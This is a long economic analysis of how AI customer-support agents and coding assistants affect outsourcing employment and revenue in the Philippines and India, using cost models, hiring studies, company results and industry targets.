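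Scores also depend on what researchers count as AI. *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) uses an older American index that covers a wider range of AI applications. On its scale of 0 to 100, bus drivers and aircraft mechanics score about 50. In the ILO index they score 0.18 and 0.19, not far above the bottom. This difference matters for remittances because many migrants do semi-skilled manual work. The ranking of countries hardly changed, though, when Murugan and colleagues replaced the ILO scores with two other sets (the rank correlations were 0.99). All three versions use the same employment data and assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, so their agreement doesn't show that the data are accurate or that the assumption is correct.

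### Electricity, internet access and the pace of change

Demombynes and colleagues applied their index to surveys of about 3 million workers in 25 countries. Average exposure was 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income ones and 49 in upper-middle-income ones, compared with 62 in the United States. They then checked whether workers had electricity at home, as a rough guide to whether they had it at work. About 41 per cent of workers in low-income countries had no electricity at home, compared with 5 per cent in lower-middle-income countries. Their World Bank blog post on the research, *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, predicts that the effects will be "more muted and slower to materialize" in many developing countries, especially where power or internet access is limited.

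This is a sensible prediction for farmers, market traders and most others who sell to their neighbours, but it does not apply to outsourcing. Call centres already have reliable power and a good connection, so their workers are not among the 41 per cent. Poor infrastructure in the home country also does not protect jobs that depend on whether a foreign client or employer adopts AI.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found a similar imbalance within developing countries. Their study covers 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's employment. Compared with rich countries, developing countries have a smaller share of jobs that AI could automate and about the same share of jobs in which it could make workers more productive. But even in low-income countries, people in jobs that AI could automate usually have internet access, whereas many of those who could benefit from AI do not. Job losses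 may therefore come before productivity gains. This finding seems more relevant to countries that export office work than the World Bank's average does, but it only concerns which workers AI can reach and includes no estimate of when jobs will be lost or how many.

### From exposure to jobs

People use AI more in countries with higher exposure scores, but white-collar employment and income per person predict use just as well. In a country that scores 0.10 higher than another, working-age people use Anthropic's Claude about 12 times as much on average, and the share who use any generative AI is about 20 percentage points higher by Microsoft's estimates. Once Murugan and colleagues included both white-collar employment and income, the exposure score added almost nothing to the prediction.

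Exposure is a much weaker guide to employment. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 per cent, while studies in Denmark found effects of less than 1 per cent. Denmark's workforce is about as exposed as that of the United States. The review argues that exposure measures show what is technically feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. The ILO advises governments to treat the scores as early warnings and to combine them with data on employment, wages and job changes.

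The scores also go out of date. Between 2023 and 2025, Gmyrek and colleagues lowered the scores of many clerical jobs because two years of experience had shown that tasks such as taking meeting notes still needed a lot of human effort. They also raised the scores of web developers and financial analysts. The 2025 index describes the technology at the start of that year, before agents could finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. The score of 0.57 for programmers is probably too low now, and some of the reductions for clerks may have been premature.

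## How AI changes the decision to send work abroad

Whether an exposed job disappears depends on what the alternatives would cost the client. A retailer in Ohio can employ people nearby to answer customers' questions or pay a firm in Manila to do it. It can now also have an AI system answer first and keep people for the questions the system can't resolve.

### When it pays to try AI first

A contact is a question that a customer sends by chat, email or phone. An offshore worker handles a contact at a cost of h, and an AI system attempts one at a cost of a. The system resolves a share r of all contacts and passes the rest to a person. Some of its answers are wrong, which adds an expected cost of e per resolved contact from losses such as refunds the client did not owe or customers who leave.

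If offshore workers handle everything, each contact costs h. If AI goes first, the client pays a on every contact, bears e on the share r and pays h on the remaining 1 − r. The average cost per contact is then

a + re + (1 − r)h

AI first is cheaper when this comes to less than h. Subtracting (1 − r)h from both sides leaves a + re < rh, and dividing by r gives the condition

a/r + e < h

The left side is the full cost of a contact that AI resolves, including the money spent on attempts that failed.

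Suppose a is $0.50, r is 0.6, e is $0.40 and h is $3. Then a/r + e is $0.83 + $0.40 = $1.23, well below $3. The average contact costs $0.50 + $0.24 + $1.20 = $1.94, a saving of 35 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, even a system that resolves only about one contact in five would break even.

The formula leaves out the irritation of customers who explain a problem to a machine and then have to repeat it to a person. A client that cares about this can add it to *a*.

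### How much demand would have to grow

In the example, people handle 40 of every 100 contacts. The number of contacts would have to rise to 2.5 times its old level to give them as much work as before, because 40 per cent of 250 is 100. If AI resolves a share r of all contacts, the multiple is 1/(1 − r). It rises steeply as AI improves, from 2 when AI resolves half of all contacts to 10 when it resolves nine tenths.

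Growth of that size seems unlikely in customer support. For a 35 per cent fall in cost to multiply contacts by 2.5, every 1 per cent off the cost would have to bring roughly 2.1 per cent more contacts. Customers mostly write in because a parcel is late or a password has stopped working, and the retailer's costs don't affect how often that happens. Still, some people who used to give up in a telephone queue will now ask, and some companies will start to offer help at night or in new languages. Such growth is more likely in software, because cheaper programming makes new projects worth starting.

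The multiple is too high, however, if AI mainly resolves the easy contacts. Suppose the 60 per cent that it resolves would have cost only $1.50 each offshore. The other 40 per cent must then cost $5.25 each for the average to be $3, so people keep 70 per cent of their old work rather than 40 per cent. Contacts would have to rise by only 43 per cent to make up for the loss. The client's saving also shrinks, from $1.06 a contact to $0.16. In the condition, h should therefore be the cost of the contacts that AI resolves, which may be well below the average.

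### Prices and resolution rates in 2026

Few sellers publish their prices, but the company formerly called Intercom does so for Fin, its AI support agent. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives the price as $0.99 for each chat or email that Fin resolves, with no charge when a customer asks for a person. This price replaces a/r, because the client does not pay for failed attempts. Salesforce (2026), which completed its purchase of the company in September, puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76 per cent. Intercom had put it at 67 per cent in March.

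No comparable figure exists for e, so the table keeps the example's $0.40. It also keeps the example's $3 for an offshore contact and uses $6 for a domestic one. The $6 comes from Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation*, which gives it as the average cost of a human contact anywhere. Fin sells AI, so it has reason to choose a high number.

| How the client handles contacts | Cost per contact, example (r = 0.6) | Cost per contact, Fin's price and rate (r = 0.76) |
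|---|---|---|
| Domestic staff only | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Offshore staff only | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| AI first, then domestic staff | $3.14 | $2.50 |
| AI first, then offshore staff | $1.94 | $1.78 |

At Fin's published price and resolution rate, AI backed by domestic staff costs less than an offshore team without AI. Offshore staff are still the cheaper backup, but they now save the client $0.72 per contact, compared with $3 when people did everything. A client with 100,000 contacts a year used to save $300,000 by going abroad and would now save $72,000. An overseas office or contract also has fixed costs, such as security audits, travel and managers who work odd hours. If those come to $100,000 a year, the client saves money by bringing home the contacts that AI fails to resolve, and Manila loses that work too.

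When the share of contacts handled without a person rose from 67 to 76 per cent in about six months, the contacts left for people fell from 33 in every 100 to 24, a drop of 27 per cent. To keep the amount of human work the same as before automation, total contacts would now have to grow to more than 4 times their earlier number, up from 3 times.

These figures make AI look somewhat better than it is. If a customer reads Fin's answer and leaves without replying, Fin counts the contact as resolved and charges the client, even if the customer was dissatisfied. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Suppose one in ten "resolved" customers has really given up. With h at $3, using AI first still saves money unless each of those customers costs the client more than about $20. The loss is probably smaller than that for a shop that sells phone cases,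 but it may be larger for a bank. Fin also charges $0.99 for some contacts that it hands to a person after completing a set procedure, and its published price does not cover phone calls. Clark notes in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that large companies pay for integration and governance controls in addition to the model.

The main opposing forecast comes from Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises corporate buyers. It expects that by 2030 resolving a customer's query with AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore consumer-service workers cost per query. It expects this because data centres will become more expensive, AI vendors will stop subsidising prices to grow, and AI will handle harder cases that need more computing. If this is right, AI will not be cheaper than offshore workers for much of the work now done in Manila.

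Fin's price would have to triple in about four years for this to happen. An end to subsidies could account for part of that increase. The argument from harder cases is weaker, because hard cases also take people longer, so the cost of using AI on them should be compared with the human cost of the same cases, not with today's average. Gartner also expects rules that guarantee access to a person to raise human-assisted contacts by 30 per cent by 2028. That would increase the contacts Fin leaves to people from 24 in every 100 to about 31. The additional seven or so would matter to the people who answer them, but they are few compared with the 76 that Fin handles.

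### How AI makes offshore workers better

AI can also help the worker in Manila do the job, and the best evidence on this comes largely from the Philippines. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to small businesses in the United States for a large American software company. Most of the agents (89 per cent) worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and many worked for outsourcing firms.

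The company gave agents a tool built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. It suggested replies based on the chat so far and linked to technical documents, and the agent could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Access spread gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because two trainers taught everyone in small groups and the budget limited the number of licences. Members of the same team therefore got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare how agents' work changed once they had it with how their colleagues' work changed over the same months without it.

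Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 per cent, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work.

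Agents' English became more fluent, especially among those abroad. Customers were politer and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. Agents kept some of their gains when the AI tool was down, so they had apparently learned from it.

If offshore workers produce 15 per cent more per hour, h in the cost condition falls from $3 to $2.61. That alone does not move work out of rich countries, because domestic staff can use the same tool. If their output rises as much, their cost falls from $6 to $5.22, and the saving from going abroad shrinks from $3 to $2.61. Work moves only if AI helps offshore workers more than domestic staff, or removes a reason for keeping work at home.

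AI could most obviously send work abroad by reducing language problems. Suppose a client believes that accents and misunderstandings on some delicate kind of work would cost it $4 per contact in lost goodwill. Added to $3 for staff, that brings the offshore cost to $7, so the client keeps the work at home for $6. If AI cuts the goodwill cost to $2 and staff costs by 13% in both places, the total falls to $4.61 offshore and $5.22 at home, and the work goes abroad.

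New work from rich countries could well offset a 15 per cent gain in contacts handled per hour, since offshore workers would need only 15 per cent more contacts to keep their hours. Full automation is much harder to offset. If half of a market's contacts are offshore and AI resolves 76 per cent of all contacts, only 24 in 100 still need a person. Even if all of those moved abroad, offshore workers would have less than half the contacts they started with. They could gain only if they had held less than 24 per cent of the market at the start. Offshore locations with a small share, such as newer ones in Africa, therefore have a better chance of gaining work than Manila. They may also benefit from the AI assistant, because if a beginner using it matches a colleague with months of practice, clients have less reason to pay for the Philippines' experience.

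### Who keeps the gain

When AI raises output, the contract determines who benefits at first. Suppose an outsourcing firm supplies workers who each handle three contacts an hour, and an AI tool raises this to 3.45.

If the client pays by the hour, an AI tool lets it buy 13 per cent fewer hours for the same work. At $9 an hour, its cost per contact drops from $3 to $2.61. The client keeps the whole gain and the outsourcing firm loses revenue, so the firm has little reason to introduce the tool unless the client insists.

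If the client pays $3 per resolved contact, the firm earns $10.35 for the same hour. Its owners, its staff and the tool's seller share the extra $1.35 until the contract comes up for renewal and a rival offers to do the work for less.

Workers may gain little under either contract. The agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied typically earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, and managers said the bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of take-home pay. If bonuses were 30 per cent of pay and grew in line with output, a 15 per cent rise in output would raise pay by 4.5 per cent. An employer can also raise the targets. The economists had no data on wages or total hiring, and they note that a company could respond to beginners' improved performance by hiring more of them or by developing AI that replaces them.

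When clients pay per result, AI can replace workers abroad without reducing recorded exports. A Manila firm that charges $300 for 100 resolved contacts could buy 76 of them from Fin, an American software company's AI service, for about $75 and leave 24 to its staff. The Philippines would still record $300 of service exports, but about three quarters of the contacts would no longer need a worker there. The money that had paid those workers would go to the firm's owners and the American company. This could not last long, since the client can also buy from Fin.

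Sellers of AI have made it easy for companies to try it on work they now send abroad. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive explains that the company bears much of the risk under its pricing, because it earns less when Fin performs worse than expected. A client can therefore try Fin on some of this work and pay nothing for the contacts that obviously go wrong.

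### Hiring programmers in India

Software work gives a more direct test of whether AI draws jobs abroad. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) followed 5,414 multinational companies that were already customers of GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and managing code. In January 2023, GitHub launched a version of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for large companies.

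Companies in this sample that chose to adopt AI early were larger and had been hiring faster than the rest, so a simple comparison would mislead. The study instead used the dates of each company's scheduled GitHub contract review, which both sides had set before Copilot went on sale. A review brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers, which makes it easier to approve a new product. A year after its review, a company was about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than one still waiting, and its technical hiring was 7.6 per cent lower. If Copilot caused the whole difference, companies that adopted because of the review cut quarterly technical hiring by about 29 per cent, though the margin of error is wide enough to include no effect. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent, but hiring of experienced ones did not clearly change. There was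 no sign of extra layoffs.

Companies responded to better tools by hiring fewer beginners, which is hard to reconcile with the hope based on the customer-support study. Beginners in that study gained the most from AI, and experiments with programmers have found similar gains.

Raymond and Dillon compared technical hiring in India with hiring in the headquarters country for 4,509 companies that already had staff in India. A year after the review, hiring was about 6 per cent lower in India and 3 per cent lower at home. The estimate for India is so imprecise that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of roughly 35 per cent to a rise of 36 per cent. They conclude that there is no evidence of a shift towards India, and that the slowdown there may have been somewhat steeper.

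The paper gives reasons why AI could have either increased or reduced offshoring. An assistant that explains unfamiliar code should be most useful to engineers far from headquarters, who have fewer colleagues to ask. But offshored tasks tend to be easier to automate, and a company may find it less embarrassing to stop hiring in Bengaluru than at home.

The study provides little evidence about India's large outsourcing firms because it covers companies headquartered in the Americas and Europe and counts their own employees. It would miss a bank that ended a contract with an Indian supplier. The study period also ended in June 2025, when coding assistants mostly completed lines and answered questions. Today's AI agents come closer to replacing junior engineers, in India and elsewhere.

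### Companies that changed their minds

Some companies replaced support staff with AI and then went back to hiring people. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish lender that lets shoppers pay in instalments. It launched an AI assistant in February 2024 and said the assistant did the work of 700 people and cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and the result was "lower quality". Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported that he said in September that the company "probably over indexed a little bit" on cutting costs.

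Klarna did not go back to its old way of working, though. By the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said, the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. The company also said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Customer Experience Dive, which reported these claims, also quotes an analyst who says customers complained of generic answers to complicated questions. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million over the year, but its active users grew by 32 per cent, so spending per user fell by about 10 per cent. Klarna had said in May that the assistant handled two thirds of all inquiries. At that share, inquiries would have to triple before human agents had as many to handle as they would have had without the assistant, and the number of active users grew by only 32 per cent.

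AI did not produce all of the earlier savings. Fintech Takes, citing Klarna's prospectus, notes that these costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and then to $203 million in 2024.

Klarna's new hiring also did not send work back to outsourcing firms. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski wanted remote staff who log in when they choose, as Uber drivers do, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna outsources. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported 49 per cent fewer employees than three years before.

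In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. It reversed the decision on 21 August. The bank's statement, printed in the Cootamundra Herald, called the cut an "error", said the roles were not redundant and apologised to the staff. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 330 hours of work a week, which is nine or ten full-time jobs, far fewer than the 45 the bank planned to cut.

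The reversal followed weeks of pressure from staff and their union, according to Information Age. Workers at a contractor in Manila can't put the same pressure on a client in Sydney. A client that regrets cancelling a contract can hire people at home, return to the old contractor or choose a cheaper one.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20 per cent had cut agents because of AI. Most reported steady staff numbers while serving more customers, which already means less human work per customer. The firm predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI for cuts will rehire by 2027, for similar work under different job titles. In a separate forecast, Gartner (2026) warns that companies that cut quickly risk "expensive rollbacks". Both forecasts date from early 2026, however, and Fin's published resolution rate has risen nine percentage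 points since March.

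## What has happened to outsourcing jobs in the Philippines and India

At 2026 prices, many clients could save money by using AI for support work now done in Manila, but most have not yet made the switch. The Philippine outsourcing industry ended 2025 larger than ever, and most of India's big software exporters were adding staff in late 2026. But job growth in the Philippine industry has fallen to about half its earlier pace, and the Indian firms' clients are demanding lower prices because AI makes the work quicker.

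### Philippine jobs and revenue

The Philippine industry calls itself IT-BPM, a label that covers IT services as well as BPO, but most of it is call centres. They brought in 83 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2024 and employed 89 per cent of its workers, according to AMRO, a body that monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. The industry as a whole accounted for about 64 per cent of the country's services exports.

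The table uses figures from the industry association, IBPAP. *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) reports the projections and both sets of targets. The last column is revenue divided by the number of workers.

| Year | Workers (millions) | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.57 | 32.5 | $20,700 |
| 2023 | 1.70 | 35.5 | $20,900 |
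| 2024 | 1.82 | 38.0 | $20,900 |
| 2025 | 1.90 | 40.0 | $21,100 |
| 2026, projected | 1.96 | 42.3 | $21,600 |
| 2027, projected | 1.99 | 45.3 | $22,800 |
| 2028, downside case | 1.85 | 43.3 | $23,400 |
| 2028, best case | 2.14 | 50.5 | $23,600 |
| 2028, original target | 2.50 | 59.0 | $23,600 |

Employment grew by about 8 per cent in 2023, 7 per cent in 2024 and 4 per cent in 2025. The 2025 increase came to around 80,000 jobs, and SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026* notes that the industry still grew faster than its global market. Contact centres added roughly 60,000 of those jobs and reached 1.68 million, the economist JC Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The rest of the industry therefore grew by something like 10 per cent, though from a base of only 200,000 workers. (Published growth rates for 2025 range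 from 3.7 to 4.4 per cent. The lowest may describe contact centres alone, since 60,000 is 3.7 per cent of 1.62 million.)

### The lower targets for 2028

In July 2026 IBPAP cut its targets for 2028 from 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue to between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers and between $43.3 and $50.5 billion. At the bottom of that range, the industry would employ 50,000 fewer people than in 2025 but earn 8 per cent more. Jack Madrid, the association's president, blamed AI, buyers who take longer to decide, and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Poland and Colombia. The downside case also allows for domestic problems, including a shortage of skilled workers and policies that put off investors.

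Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an over-ambitious target. The industry would have needed to grow by 9.6 per cent a year to go from 1.9 million workers in 2025 to 2.5 million by 2028. The new best case requires growth of about 4 per cent a year, close to what the industry achieved in 2025. The cut alone does not prove that AI caused a shock to employment.

That conclusion is sound, but the old target was more realistic than the 9.6 per cent figure suggests. When the association set the target in 2022, meeting it required growth of about 8 per cent a year. The industry grew that fast in 2023 and nearly that fast in 2024. The required rate rose to 9.6 per cent only because growth fell so far short in 2025, and that slowdown still needs an explanation.

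IBPAP has cut its targets for jobs and revenue by equal proportions, 14 per cent in the best case and about 26 per cent in the downside case. Revenue per worker is therefore almost the same as in the 2022 plan, which gives little sign that the association expects AI to let each worker do much more. The cuts look more like lost business than the same business done by fewer people. AI could still be the cause, because a client that gives half its queries to software reduces both revenue and jobs. Lower prices could also hide a rise in the number of queries each worker handles.

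Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* describes the industry as growing without adding jobs. That description fits the forecasts better than the results so far. By the paper's own figures, revenue growth exceeded employment growth by 1 percentage point in 2023 and by 0.6 points in 2025. The association projects a wider gap, especially in 2027, when it expects revenue to rise by 7 per cent and employment by 1.5 per cent.

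### Workers on "floating status"

Unions say the totals conceal job losses. Philippine law lets employers put workers on floating status, in which they remain employed but go unpaid for up to six months while they wait for a new assignment. Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, and unions argue that employers use floating status instead when a foreign client cancels or shrinks a contract. They want a law, the Magna Carta for BPO Workers, to close what they see as a loophole dating from 1974.

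Nearshore Americas reports that the Indian firm Wipro put about 400 employees in Cebu on floating status in late 2025, allegedly for poor performance. It also reports that the American firm TTEC allegedly put at least 1,500 call-centre workers at several sites on floating status. Dozens of former TTEC employees complained to the labour department that they lost their jobs because Verizon, a US telephone company, had ended its contract.

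These cases involve about 1,900 people, or 0.1 per cent of the workforce. The industry's headcount grew by about 40 times that number in 2025. The true number of people out of work is probably well above 1,900, since workers have little reason to file complaints while they still hope for a new assignment, but nobody has published a count. It is unclear whether IBPAP's headcount includes people on floating status. If it does, it overstates how many are working and earning.

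Neither case is clearly about AI. Verizon may have automated the calls, moved them to another contractor or brought them back to the United States, as US regulators are pressing telephone companies to do. The reports are better evidence of how little protection these workers have when a contract ends, whatever the reason. They also show why layoffs caused by AI could take months to appear in Philippine statistics.

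Over the same period, other companies expanded. Concentrix, a large call-centre operator, announced a site in Quezon City that it expects to create 4,000 jobs, and Omega Healthcare talked of doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of 2026.

### Why growth does not rule out displacement

Employment depends on how much work clients send and how much each worker gets through:

jobs = volume of work / work done per person

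The industry's totals show how many jobs were added, but not how much the volume of work or output per worker changed. If the total rose from 1.82 to 1.90 million in 2025, jobs grew by 4.4 per cent. Clients may have sent 4.4 per cent more work, with each worker doing as much as before. But if a fifth of the workers had an AI assistant that raised their output by 15 per cent (the average gain in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues), output per worker across the industry would have risen by 3 per cent and the volume of work by about 7.5 per cent. Handling that volume without the assistant would have required some 57,000 more workers.

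Even those 57,000 would not measure the jobs lost to AI. Some clients might have sent the extra work only because the assistant made it cheaper, in which case the jobs would not have existed without AI either. The calculation also leaves out work that never reached Manila because an American company automated it at home. To estimate AI's effect, an economist would need to work out what clients would have bought without it, perhaps by comparing otherwise similar contracts where AI was introduced at different times. Punongbayan points out that industry totals do not isolate AI's impact, since firms can cut some positions while expanding others.

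Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, goes further and argues from the same totals that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies pay for more of them (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*). Employment in Philippine call centres rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, and unemployment has fallen since 2021 in both the Philippines and India. Slok sees this as an example of Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

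Much of that doubling came before AI systems could resolve a customer's query. Employment growth has slowed as these systems have improved. Slok's argument would suggest the opposite, although other factors may have caused the slowdown. The unemployment rates are even weaker evidence about outsourcing, because they start in 2021, during the pandemic, and the industry employs only 3.8 per cent of Philippine workers. If AI had eliminated 100,000 call-centre jobs and none of those workers had found new ones, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

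Madrid makes the optimistic case more cautiously. Zapanta's *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* quotes him as saying that AI has affected some jobs but "we have not really seen it scale yet". If he is right, the figures to 2025 are little guide to what widespread use of AI would do.

### Falling prices in India

India's largest outsourcing firms mainly sell software work and publish results every quarter. Their financial year runs from April to March, so the latest results, for July to September 2026, fall in the 2027 financial year. The table shows four of the five largest firms, as reported in EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), with revenue growth at constant exchange rates.

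| Company | Revenue growth on the previous quarter | Change in employees | Company's revenue forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | 2.3% | +6,450 | 2.5% to 4% growth in the year to March 2027 |
| Infosys | 1.2% | +4,480 | 1% to 2% growth in the year to March 2027 |
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | 0.5% | +4,258 | none |
| Wipro | 0% | −6,716 | −1.5% to 0.5% in the next quarter |

Infosys cut its forecast for revenue growth in the 2027 financial year to 1–2 per cent, from 1.5–3 per cent in July. Its finance chief attributed the cut to less work from clients, especially in retail and technology, and to lower prices as rivals compete and clients expect more productivity, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*. Revenue from North America, which makes up more than half of the total, was 1.5 per cent lower than a year before.

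The bank BNP Paribas found the same pressure in the results of 15 Indian IT firms, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Clients want the firms to pass on the productivity gains from AI, which shrinks the older part of the business. The bank expects revenue, excluding acquisitions, to grow more slowly this financial year than last. Investors seem to have expected worse, since the firms' shares rose by a median of 5 per cent after the results, but they had fallen by about 23 per cent earlier in 2026.

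Infosys's own figures show that its older business is shrinking. Infosys (2026) reported revenue of $5,082 million for April to June, with 8.2 per cent from AI, and $5,145 million for the next quarter, with 10.5 per cent from AI. AI revenue therefore rose from about $417 million to $540 million, while all other revenue fell 1.3 per cent, from about $4,665 million to $4,605 million. However, each company decides for itself what counts as AI revenue, so part of the shift may be old work under a new label.

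The weaker rupee makes these results look better in rupees than in dollars. Infosys's revenue for the latest quarter was 10.7 per cent higher than a year earlier in rupees but only 1.3 per cent higher in dollars. The dollar figure matters more for India's ability to pay for imports.

Lower prices have not yet cut much into profits. TCS kept an operating margin of 24 per cent and Infosys kept 21 per cent. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) credits AI-based productivity measures and tighter cost control. The weak rupee probably helped too, since these firms earn mostly foreign currency and pay most of their staff in rupees. If so, they will find it harder to absorb further price cuts once the rupee stops falling, and they may try to reduce payroll costs.

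### Hiring and layoffs at the large Indian firms

The five largest firms (the four in the table and Tech Mahindra) added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. Large cuts at TCS had held down the 2025 figure (Das 2026, *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*).

TCS accounts for more than the whole improvement. Its workforce shrank by about 15,000 in those months of 2025, when it gained 5,000 people in the first quarter and lost nearly 20,000 in the second. This year it grew by 13,537. The other four firms together therefore added only about 2,500 people this year, down from roughly 18,000 the year before. Wipro's large cut explains part of that fall, but hiring by the other three must have slowed as well.

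TCS had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026, some 15,000 fewer than in June 2025. Das says the company decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people in the earlier cut, but TCS had announced plans to lay off 2 per cent of its staff, or about 12,000. The rest presumably left and were not replaced. Republic World's *Tata Consultancy Services Q2 FY 26 Results Out* attributes the cuts to skills the company no longer needed and staff it could not place elsewhere. AI may have made some of those skills redundant, but so may the ordinary decline of older software.

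Headcount also excludes subcontractors. TCS used more of them in the latest quarter, in India and abroad, to provide skills that its clients wanted and its own staff lacked.

### Foreign companies' own offices in India

Weak hiring at Infosys or Wipro does not necessarily mean that India is losing work, because many foreign companies, such as banks, retailers and manufacturers, now employ their own software engineers, accountants and analysts there instead of outsourcing the work. Nasscom, the Indian industry association, and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 of these offices, known as global capability centres (GCCs), in the year to March 2024. They had 1.9 million staff and $64.6 billion in revenue, which had grown by almost 10 per cent a year over the previous five years.

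The centres employ more people than the five largest IT firms, so even modest growth there could outweigh stagnation at those firms. If the centres grew by 5 per cent a year, they would add 95,000 jobs, about three times as many as the five firms would add if they kept up their pace from the first half of this financial year.

Some of those jobs would be transfers from contractors. When a bank ends a contract with Wipro and hires engineers for its own office in Hyderabad, the contractor's headcount falls and the GCC's rises, but India may gain no jobs. The change makes little difference to the national accounts, because the parent company's payments to its Indian office also count as service exports. The engineers may be better off if the bank pays more.

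These centres also began growing long before generative AI, so their growth does not show that AI is drawing work to India. Raymond and Dillon found no evidence of such a shift among multinationals with their own staff there. A GCC would not protect the work for long either, because a company that owns its Indian office can automate tasks there without renegotiating a contract, and it keeps the whole saving.

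The Philippines has far fewer such centres. They have created just over 20,000 jobs there, according to Nearshore Americas, though the industry association hopes they will move the country towards better-paid work.

### Beginners

A company can shrink without laying anyone off if it stops replacing people who leave. Infosys loses about 12.7 per cent of its staff a year, or roughly 42,000 people. If it hired nobody for six months, it would shrink by about 21,000. The effects of AI should therefore appear first among people looking for their first job.

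India's large outsourcing firms are still hiring new graduates. TCS offered jobs to 25,000 for this financial year, and 24,000 had started work by the end of September, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Infosys hired 8,000 between July and September and plans to hire about 20,000 for the year. At HCLTech, graduates made up 6,136 of the 6,450 people added in the quarter.

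In the year to March 2022, at the height of the pandemic boom in software, TCS hired about 100,000 graduates and Infosys 85,000. This year the two companies together plan to hire about a quarter as many. Most of the fall happened by early 2024, when the boom had ended and AI could do little more than suggest lines of code, so AI probably did not cause it. But AI may be one reason graduate hiring has not recovered.

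The firms favour graduates among the people they still hire, which is harder to reconcile with Raymond and Dillon's finding that Western multinationals hired fewer junior engineers after adopting AI. This may be because contractors whose clients insist on cheaper work can employ beginners on low pay and give them AI tools, which tend to help beginners most. Hiring may also lag behind the technology. Indian firms recruit on campuses months before graduates start, so this year's intake partly reflects decisions made before the latest AI agents came out. The number of offers for the year from April 2027 will be a better test of AI's effect on graduate hiring.

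Philippine employment totals don't distinguish beginners from experienced staff. Madrid says that companies have found other positions for the entry-level workers affected by AI trials, but he bases this on conversations with member firms and gives no numbers. Even if every firm did so, school leavers could still find fewer openings, because the reassigned workers would fill vacancies that might have gone to new recruits.

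Punongbayan urges policymakers to watch new entrants for this reason, and cites an August 2026 Stanford study of US payrolls. In occupations exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 lagged behind that of their peers in less exposed jobs, mostly because companies hired fewer of them. The researchers do not claim that AI caused this. The result may also not apply well to the Philippines, where call-centre recruits often cost a client less than a third of what an American would. But training is a concern there too, because AI first takes over the simple queries that recruits learn on. If firms keep only the difficult work, someone will have to pay beginners while they learn it, and Punongbayan suggests paid apprenticeships.

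### American proposals against offshoring

AI might make US clients hesitate to send work abroad, and so might two federal proposals that would make offshore call centres more expensive or less attractive.

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025, and a House version followed in August. The bill would require employers to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). The department would put these employers on a public list, which would bar them from federal grants and guaranteed loans. A company could get off the list by bringing the work back.

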